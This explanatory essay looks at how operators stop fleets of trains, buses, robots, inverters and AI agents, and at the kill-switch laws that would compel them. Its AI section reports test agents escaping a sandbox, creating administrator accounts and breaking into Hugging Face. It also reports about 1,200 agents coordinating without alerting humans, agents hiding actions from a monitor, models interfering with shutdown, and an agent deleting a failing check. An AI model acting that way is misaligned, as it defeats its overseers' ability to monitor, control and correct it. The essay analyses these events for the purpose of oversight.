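On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent false alarms in north-west Poland that delayed more than 20 trains, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Railway radios also played the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin that weekend. On Sunday 27 August, five trains halted near Białystok, in the north-east, in the morning and left again after a few minutes. Five passenger trains halted there at about noon, according to Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn*.

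Police arrested two men in Białystok the same day, on charges that carry up to eight years in prison. One was a serving police officer, who was dismissed from the force, and both men went into custody for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). Two days after the arrests, false alarms stopped 25 trains in four regions by early afternoon, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

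A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish security website, said the incidents were probably pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had broken into anything.

The head of PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK), which manages the network, maintained that false alarms never affected safety. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, he said they delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and somewhat over ten minutes. Poland's internal security agency (ABW) treated a later case as more serious. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. The agency accused him of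 creating a risk of a large-scale disaster but did not explain how a stopped train would cause one.

The accident figures fit PLK's account better. *Raport roczny za rok 2024*, the annual report of the national rail accident board (Państwowa Komisja Badania Wypadków Kolejowych), lists ten accidents in a category that covers both people hurt by sudden braking and people who jump on or fall off moving trains. There were nearly 1,000 unjustified alarms that year.

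### Who sends the alarms

Misuse began before 2023. Z Biegiem Szyn, a Polish railway magazine, cites 706 alarms in 2021, of which 460 came from unidentified senders. In its report for 2018, the rail regulator mentioned thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel and gravel.

The accident board's figures for the two most recent years separate outsiders from railway staff. (The number of outside alarms in 2023 is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.)

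| Alarms on PLK's network | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the railway | 676 | 806 |
| From railway staff, unjustified | 110 | 164 |
| From railway staff, justified | 70 | 63 |
| Total | 856 | 1,033 |

Only 6% of the alarms in 2024 were justified. If each false alarm stops five trains for five minutes, as happened near Białystok, false alarms cause about 6.4 train-hours of delay for every justified alarm. The system is probably still worth keeping, because that delay is a small loss if even a small fraction of the justified alarms prevented a collision.

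A perfect check on the sender's identity would have removed the 806 outside alarms. Of the 227 that remained, 72% would still have been unjustified, because drivers and dispatchers make mistakes too.

### Why the replacement is slow

After the August 2023 incidents, PLK promised to replace its analogue radios faster. It estimated the cost at about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would pay. According to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, PLK expected to need another year, and the train companies still had to replace 42% of their devices.

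The old alarm has stayed in use longer than that estimate. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PLK could not switch it off completely until GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways, was running, and that it could give no completion date. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (2024) blamed the delay on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a contractor that it said was not trying hard enough. As a stopgap, PLK began replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-imitate alarm, which it planned to start studying in 2025.

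GSM-R entered full service on the first lines in December 2025. With the sections added in early 2026, it covers about 1,500 km, according to *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) by PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK). The project the ministry described covers about 13,800 km. PLK claims that the system greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms, but it has not been in service long enough to test this.

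Moving to GSM-R is difficult because an alarm has to reach every train in the area. A locomotive with only the old radio will miss a genuine alarm from a dispatcher with only the new one. The new system may also stop trains differently. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania migracji do GSM-R*, listed area-wide braking among the migration problems. A standard GSM-R emergency call alerts drivers and leaves the braking to them, so designers who want an automatic stop have to add it.

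### Remote access to buses

A person with a radio in Poland can stop only the trains within range, but a manufacturer that can reach its products over the internet isn't limited by distance. However, far fewer people can use the manufacturer's access.

Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in 2025 in a disused mine, where no outside network could interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could reach each of its buses directly to update software and run diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" Yutong could stop or disable a bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

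Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus this way. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) quotes a German outlet that went further than Ruter, claiming the tests showed that 850 buses in Norway could be controlled and stopped from China.

Yutong denied that software could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The company added in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions. The Danish operator Movia told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that advisers from a Norwegian university had found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Movia also said the problem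 concerns all vehicles with this kind of electronics, not only Chinese buses.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because anyone who can cut a bus's power can disable it without controlling its steering or brakes. Yutong's description of its updates is harder to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. Independent testers could settle this by sending a parked bus an update that tries to cut its power.

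### Tractors that would not start

Someone reportedly locked stolen farm machines remotely in 2022. Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and moved some of them 1,100 km to Chechnya. The thieves then found they could not use the machines, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News.

The evidence is thin. DW notes that CNN relied on one unnamed source in Melitopol. Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer, Agrotek, with disabling the machines, whereas The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) says the reports do not specify who did it.

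If the account is right, the lock did what its owner wanted. The same function could idle thousands of tractors at harvest time if a thief obtained the access codes or a government forced the holder to use them. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but any such switch requires trusting whoever holds it, which is also a main objection to building switches into AI chips.

The tractors also suggest a safer design, a lock that only prevents the next start. It does not halt a combine on a public road or a bus in a tunnel, and a manufacturer rarely needs more to deal with theft or unpaid bills.

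### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid. Many are connected to the internet so that their makers can monitor and update them. If an attacker switched off enough of them at once, the sudden loss of power could destabilise the grid.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that experts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese solar inverters in the United States. According to heise online's *Malicious communication devices discovered in solar inverters in the USA*, the claim came from two unnamed informants, who would not identify the makers or say how many devices they had found. China's embassy in Washington accused critics of stretching the idea of national security to smear Chinese infrastructure.

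The US Department of Energy then had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the laboratories found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. In two cases, the communications differed from the official documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless.

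Finding no hidden devices in 30 inverters makes widespread tampering unlikely but doesn't rule out rare cases. If one inverter in ten had a hidden device, a random sample of 30 would include no affected inverters 4% of the time, compared with 74% if the share were one in 100.

A hidden device is also unnecessary if the ordinary update channel can switch an inverter off. In PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*, a European manufacturer said that inverter companies could "switch off the grid if they want to". This is a claim by a competitor of the Chinese companies, not a test result, but it would apply to European makers too.

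The US government has acted on the potential for misuse rather than proof of it. It banned foreign-produced inverters in July 2026, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026). Officials reasoned that remote connections could let foreign actors disrupt the grid, steal data or assist surveillance, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The government changed the definition of the covered inverters the following month. A ban on foreign products changes who holds remote access, but it does not stop someone from stealing a domestic maker's credentials.

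### A flaw that could pass from robot to robot

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within short radio range could take control of a robot through the function for setting up its wireless connection. That robot could then hack others nearby without human help. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, and the researchers did not report an actual outbreak.

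They said they had gone public after Unitree stopped replying. Unitree then announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners.

The faulty function was unrelated to emergency stops, but a stop relay also spreads messages from neighbour to neighbour. If those messages can carry settings or program code, an attacker can use the relay to take over the fleet. Designers can reduce this danger by limiting the relay to a short, fixed-length message that a separate circuit reads and that can only stop the robot. The worst an attacker can then do through that channel is trigger a false stop.

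Operators would have to act quickly because each infected robot can infect others. If each compromised robot took over one more every five minutes, the number would double every five minutes and reach 1,000 in about 50 minutes. An operator would have to stop or disconnect the fleet before a technician had finished examining the first robot. The stop would also have to work without the robots' main software, which the attacker might already control.

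### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against strangers is a **digital signature**, a number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. A common type is 64 bytes long and takes about half a second to send over a slow radio link at 1,000 bits a second. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels about a metre in that time.

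Keys can also cause a stop to fail, because every robot will ignore a replacement controller if a technician installs it without the right key. Each transmitter needs its own key so that the operator can revoke a stolen transmitter's key without disabling the others. Signatures don't protect against a legitimate key holder, such as a careless dispatcher or a bus manufacturer under pressure from its government.

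An attacker who cannot forge a signed message may record a real one and send it again later, which is called a **replay attack**. The timestamps or sequence numbers that guard against delayed messages also protect against replays, provided the signature covers them. But if robots accept only messages less than 30 seconds old, a robot whose clock is a minute fast will reject a genuine stop.

It makes sense for designers to set a stricter age limit on permission messages than on stop messages. A replayed permission may set the robots moving towards a person, whereas a replayed stop halts them unnecessarily.

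Neither protection helps if an attacker jams the radio. As with any lost connection, a fleet that needs a permission signal to run will stop, while one that waits for a stop command will keep moving. If the robots are safe when stationary, an unnecessary stop is usually better than a missed one. The operator can shorten the stoppage by locating the source of interference and keeping a wired connection to the controller.

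A quorum makes one false report harmless, but stops are slower and some dangers are missed. The $f+1$ rule also depends on a good estimate of $f$, the number of compromised units. A flaw like Unitree's makes $f$ hard to estimate, because an infection that has reached two robots will soon reach ten. Requiring a report from a different kind of equipment is therefore even more important against attacks than against accidental errors.

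Limiting how many units a message can stop reduces the damage even if the attacker has a valid key. Suppose a warehouse divides its 1,000 robots into 20 zones, and an alarm from a robot stops only the 50 in its own zone. A person in the control room can extend the stop to the other 950. At the earlier figure of $5 per robot-hour, a false alarm that takes an hour to clear costs $250 instead of $5,000.

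Limiting the reach of a stop delays a fleet-wide shutdown in a real emergency. If the person takes 30 seconds to decide, the other robots run for a combined 7.9 hours in the meantime. The shared brake fault from the earlier example causes one accident per 100,000 robot-hours, so the chance of an accident during the delay is about 1 in 13,000. The delay therefore adds little risk for that kind of fault, but it adds much more when a fire is spreading through the building.

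Software updates need their own limit because an update can reach every unit and change how the stop works. Releasing the update in stages would have contained the CrowdStrike crash. An attacker can get around a staged release by hiding a dormant process in the update that behaves normally during the early stages and stops every machine on a later date. Staged releases also delay security fixes, which is more serious when the flaw can spread by itself.

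Owners can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the maker. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reports that the Yutong bus can be cut off from outside contact and that operators can inspect updates before they take effect. To inspect updates, the operator has to pay people who understand the software, and a disconnected bus no longer receives urgent fixes.

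Certification can spread some of this cost among many owners, but it covers only the connections that inspectors know about. SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026) rates the alliance's own certificates as strong protection against unauthorised shutdown of inverters, "provided all remote interfaces are evaluated". An undocumented device would not meet that condition.

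### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Machine safety rules make machines easy to stop but require a deliberate action to restart them, since a needless stop usually does less harm than an injury. An attacker can exploit this by sending a false alarm, which takes seconds but may force the operator to spend half an hour checking every aisle before restarting.

If a fleet works for time $T$ between stops and takes time $r$ to restart, it can work for a share $T/(T+r)$ of the time. Suppose an attacker stops a warehouse after every 60 minutes of work. The warehouse loses 3% of its time if a restart takes two minutes, and 33% if it takes 30 minutes.

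Restarting trains faster after an alarm saves time but weakens the protection. Polish dispatchers contact the driver after an alarm and let the trains go within minutes if they find no reason for it. There are about 15 unjustified alarms for every justified one, so dispatchers have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. If they wrongly dismissed 1% of the justified alarms, about two trains or groups of trains would set off towards a real danger every three years. Reducing false alarms therefore makes restarts safer as well as saving time.

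An easy stop is most justified when the machine is safe at rest and the stop affects few machines. Anyone should be able to press a robot's stop button without a key, but it should stop only that robot or those around it. A command that stops a whole fleet can reasonably require a signature and, unless the danger is spreading quickly, a second person's approval. For buses and driverless cars, a remote command should normally bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition instead of halting it on the spot.

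Restarting needs the strictest protection. False stops can waste a great deal of a fleet's time, but an attacker who can cancel a genuine stop can start the machines while somebody is repairing them. The lockable switch on the machine still protects against this better than any message over a network.

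## Stopping AI models and agents that run in data centres

A lockable switch protects a mechanic because a lathe can't do anything without energy. An AI model in a data centre has no equivalent switch, especially when it works as an **agent**. This means a program lets the model carry out a task by itself, for example by running commands or using websites. The program often runs on one computer and the model on others, and the agent may have started more programs on machines that belong to somebody else. An operator has to decide which of these to stop and in what order.

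### What each stop leaves running

Suppose a company has 200 agents that use the same model to maintain its customer records, and one of them starts deleting records. The operator can intervene at four levels.

| What the operator stops | What this ends | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | That agent's task | The other 199 agents, the model, and any jobs the agent has started elsewhere |
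| Its credentials and network access | Its access to other systems | The agent itself, connections that are already open, and access through keys the operator doesn't know about |
| The model's service | Every agent's use of the model | Ordinary programs the agents have written, and other versions of the model |
| The computers | Everything on those machines | Copies and programs on other machines |

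Ending the process is the least disruptive way to stop an agent. It resembles a category 0 stop because the agent cannot finish or undo a change it has started.

Credentials are the digital keys that let the agent into other systems. Revoking them may not cut off access immediately, because some systems check a key only when a connection opens. However, revoking them leaves the agent in memory, so engineers can examine what it was doing.

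Shutting down the model's service stops **inference**, the calculation that produces the model's answers. None of the 200 agents can then choose a next step. But a script that one of them wrote last night can keep deleting records, because the script doesn't need the model.

Switching off the computers also stops the script, if it runs on them. But it stops everything else running on those machines, perhaps including the software that monitors the agents, and erases any evidence that exists only in memory.

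If an agent is deleting records, the operator should usually revoke its credentials before ending its process, because another agent might be using the same keys. An agent halfway through a batch of payments may need its access for a few more seconds to complete or cancel the batch, much as a robot arm in a category 1 stop needs power to brake.

Whether to stop the other 199 agents depends on the probability $q$ that they share the fault. If the deletions come from something the model learned in training, $q$ is close to 1, because all the agents use the same weights. If a malicious email misled one agent, the others may be safe until they read a similar email.

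### Ten days of stops at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the order in which its staff stopped them:

- **19 July.** After a security alert, staff stopped the active test runs.
- **20 July.** They ended six groups of programs that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts, also created by the models. They blocked the test from running at all and cut off outbound network access for work in the affected research system.
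- **By 23 July.** Staff reported that all work with that family of models had shut down, and they locked away the weights.
- **25 July.** The company stopped all training and inference related to the main model involved, including models derived from it.
- **29 July.** OpenAI reported that it had found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

The staff widened the stops as they learned more. Ending the test runs alone would have left the administrator accounts open to any other agent that had their credentials. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected group of computers from scratch, because removing the intrusions it knew about might have left others in place.

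To stop AI by command, the operator needs a complete list of what to stop, and a version that does little work, like the one found on 29 July, is easy to leave off the list. Under a lease that required every copy to get fresh permission each hour, the forgotten version would have stopped within an hour of OpenAI ending renewals for its family.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it reacts to a warning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security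 and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule reverses the burden of proof, because staff who still don't know what a severe alert means after half an hour now have to stop the work. In a letter to the company, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests had continued both times. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

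OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something of concern, so under the half-hour rule the agents could continue for an hour before anyone pauses them. If 100 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 36,000 actions in that hour. The rule is therefore better suited to trouble that builds up over days, as it did in July. According to OpenAI, its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor using lessons from that incident, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

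The pause is still a stop by command, and it depends on people answering their pagers. A timer could remove that dependence by pausing the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless a responder cancels it. OpenAI says it ultimately aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company repeated this aim to Casar and another member of Congress, but that the process still depends on people for now.

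The case for keeping people involved depends on how much each alarm stops. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor raises a false alarm in one task out of 10,000, or ten times a day. The table shows the effect of three responses, assuming each stop of the whole model lasts half an hour and the stops don't overlap.

| Response to an alarm | Work lost to false alarms |
|---|---|
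| Automatically stop the one task | 10 tasks a day, or 0.01% |
| Automatically stop the whole model | 5 hours a day, or 21% |
| Stop the whole model only if staff can't dismiss the alarm, which happens one time in ten | Half an hour a day, or 2% |

A company could therefore let software stop individual tasks immediately, and have people decide whether to stop the whole model while those tasks are on hold. This would remove most of the delay for an agent acting alone. For a group of agents working together, it would help only if the monitor could identify all of them.

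Monitoring also has to cover the right work. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the trouble arose. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever its more powerful Astra models are used with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, so a service that runs on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more.

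A monitor can also have a latent failure. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

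### Agents that refused but warned nobody

Casar writes that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a shared message board in the July incident and none of them alerted a human. According to Platformer, METR's search of the records found three to six agents that briefly considered doing so but did not.

Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of agents that judged the activity unethical and left. Another agent announced on the message board that it would not take part, and at some points agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But their refusals did not reach anyone who could stop the whole group.

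Agents also tried to halt each other for practical reasons, with mixed results. One asked the rest to hold while it prepared its next step, and they waited. Another complained that a group whose work was getting in its way had ignored its requests to pause. A third paused because it doubted that its action was authorised, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Neither the requests to pause nor the "GO" came from anyone with authority, so any agent in the fleet could try to stop or restart any other. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

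Zero alarms from 1,200 agents suggests that operators can't count on an agent to report its peers. If each had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so is

$$(1-0.0025)^{1200} \approx 5\%,$$

so the true chance per agent was probably lower than that. The agents were far from independent, however. Most of the activity came from copies of one model, which are likely to make the same choice, so adding more of them adds few chances of a warning.

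The evidence comes from one incident and shows what agents did without being asked. A company could instruct its agents to report violations and give them a direct channel to staff. Tests could measure whether the agents would use it under pressure to finish a task.

### Two stops that people ordered

OpenAI has stopped work on its most advanced models twice since the incident. In the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It stopped work again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

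OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It had used the pause to block internet access, repair software, and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems.

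The stop did not extend to every agent. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of restricted environments to test its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means that some agents had to keep running during a safety exercise prompted by other agents. OpenAI says the tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

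OpenAI's eleven-day pause was much shorter than the four months before driverless taxis returned to Wuhan. Training runs are easier to pause because no passengers are waiting and an engineer can save a run's state and continue from it later. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, whereas officials in Wuhan had promised an investigation. A fleet will usually return sooner if its owner decides when it is safe, whether or not the repair is better.

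The suspension of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026 is harder to judge because accounts of the cause differ. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), attributes the suspension to the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to the release, the Commerce Department could take both models out of service only by using an export law, which the bill's sponsors considered awkward. Lieu's office was promoting a bill that would create a more direct power, so it had reason to stress both the danger and the awkwardness. The press release offers no evidence on whether a narrower restriction would have been enough.

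Export law governs who may receive a technology. An order based on it ends customers' access to the model, which is the third level in the table of stops. The order does not in itself require the company to stop its own copies or lock away the weights, so it is a poor tool if the danger is the model's behaviour inside the company, where OpenAI's trouble started.

### Copies that nobody can recall

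All these stops worked on models whose weights stayed under one company's control. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that a company that does this can no longer enforce safeguards or revoke access if the model turns out to cause harm.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same reason for delaying such a release. He said nobody can pull weights back once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI released two open models the following month.

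A developer can still ask people to delete a model. But if 10,000 people have downloaded it and 99% comply, 100 copies remain, and each can be copied again. The developer can't send these copies a stop command, and whoever runs them can remove any lease or timer from the accompanying software.

Publishing a model's weights has advantages, including letting outside researchers study the model in detail. But once the weights are public, the developer can no longer stop the whole fleet. Only the owner of each computer can stop the copies running on it.

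### Chips that need a licence to run

One proposal would put the lease into the chips themselves, where a user can't easily remove it. Researchers at two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), set out versions of it in January 2024. A licensing scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and builds a protected circuit into it that the chip's owner can't alter.
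2. A licensing body issues a digitally signed licence for that chip, which allows a certain amount of computing or a certain period of use.
3. The protected circuit checks the signature and counts down the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until its owner loads a new licence.

The owner can carry the licence to the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. RAND's researchers call this offline licensing. The licensing body can stop a group of chips by refusing to renew their licences, without having to find the chips or send them anything.

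Both groups were mainly concerned with export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have little power over a chip once smugglers have taken it abroad. A chip that needs renewals becomes useless when its owner can't explain where it is. RAND's researchers suggested that chips with such protections might qualify for an exemption from the controls, which would give manufacturers a reason to install them. The CNAS report argued that much of the necessary technology already exists in phones and game consoles, which contain protected circuits that check signed software. It also called for further work to make these circuits hard to tamper with.

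Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected built-in controls in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He said the function that locks a lost phone is different because the owner chooses to use it and controls it. A week earlier, Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden functions in one of its chips, and the company denied that the chip had any.

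The objection has substance, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in customers trusting its products. It is strongest against chips that obey a remote stop command, because anyone who stole the signing key could stop every chip. Licences that expire are somewhat safer. A thief with the key could forge licences to keep chips running that ought to stop, but could not use it to stop the others. Those would stop wrongly only if an attacker disrupted the licensing body until their licences ran out, or if the body abused its position.

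The scheme's uses depend on how long each licence lasts. With 90-day licences, a chip whose licence the body declines to renew could keep running for up to 90 days, or 45 on average. That delay is acceptable for dealing with smuggling but too long for an emergency like the one in July. An hourly licence would be quick enough, but then any failure of the licensing body lasting more than an hour would stop chips in data centres around the world, including those that hospitals and banks depend on.

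A chip licence also cannot distinguish one agent from another, and the same chip may run a dangerous model and later a weather forecast. A licence is the only mechanism here that could stop copies of openly released weights without the cooperation of whoever runs them, but it would work only on new chips and would stop whatever else they were doing.

In May 2025, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, but it would not require a licence that lapses. Location checks only show where a chip is, though they could help officials decide which renewals to refuse if a licensing scheme ever existed.

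### European powers over systems and models

The EU AI Act has separate provisions for stopping a particular AI system and for removing a model from the market. Article 14, which does not apply yet, provides for a "stop" button in high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The button is part of a wider duty to let people oversee these systems. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too readily, and decide not to use it.

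Article 14 also normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, if a system has identified somebody from a distance by their face or another physical feature. It does not require two people to agree before the system is stopped.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require providers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents, to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market, according to The Next Web. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching new users, and recall as taking back or disabling one that users already have. If a model runs only on the provider's computers, closing access for European customers would achieve both. A recall of a model with open weights could have little effect beyond companies that are willing to comply.

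Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. It is also unclear whether the power would have helped in July. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but OpenAI says the main model involved was for internal use and was never placed on the market. A power to remove products from the market would have little effect on such a model.

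Article 93 allows the Commission to give an order, but carrying it out depends on the provider having the technical means.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US Congress would require both the means and the power to order their use. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

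- stop inference of a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow a model down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure is the closest the bill comes to defining a safe state, and it may matter more to a hospital than the shutdown.

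The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also be offering the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably be exempt, although the secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions each year.

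### What would count as an incident

The government could order a company to act only after deciding that a covered incident has occurred. The text lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
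- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All but the second would let the government step in before anyone is hurt. In tests, some models have already interfered with shutdown, and the same behaviour outside a test would be enough for an order. The last category is very broad. An agent that deletes a failing software check to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If companies had to report every such case, the department might receive so many reports that it missed the serious ones.

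Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a report under this rule would have been due by 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model. An emergency order can't help much if the government learns of the emergency that late. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, but the next victim might not notice an intrusion.

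Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit or inspection. Preserving the weights allows investigators to find the cause of the incident, but it also leaves the model ready to run again, so someone has to guard the weights.

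A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year would lose all of it in 25 days. One that earned $10 billion a year from its model would take in about $27 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which would be a stronger threat to such a company than the fines.

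### For and against the bill

Supporters argue that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut its own system down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares the requirement to brakes, which let a driver go faster. Customers may well trust an agent more if they know somebody can stop it. Under the bill, a government order requires an incident, though a credible risk could trigger the graduated measures that companies prepare. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a broader power when he praises the bill for letting the government act if a system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

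The sponsors also present the bill as an answer to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that the bill fits that case. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were being tested. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt and adds that OpenAI had not released the model. A lawyer for the government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome is uncertain. Congress could settle the question by stating that the exemption ends when a system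 affects anyone outside the test.

A broader objection is that the bill would let one official order a fleet-wide shutdown of services that millions of people use, and a mistaken order could do harm at once. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the paragraph on emergency orders doesn't mention such disruption. A requirement to state which services would fail and what would replace them would add little delay if companies had prepared the answer beforehand.

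A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply earlier in a model's life. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill covers development as well as released products and doesn't require an incident, it is better suited to a danger inside a laboratory, but officials would have to judge a harm that hasn't happened.

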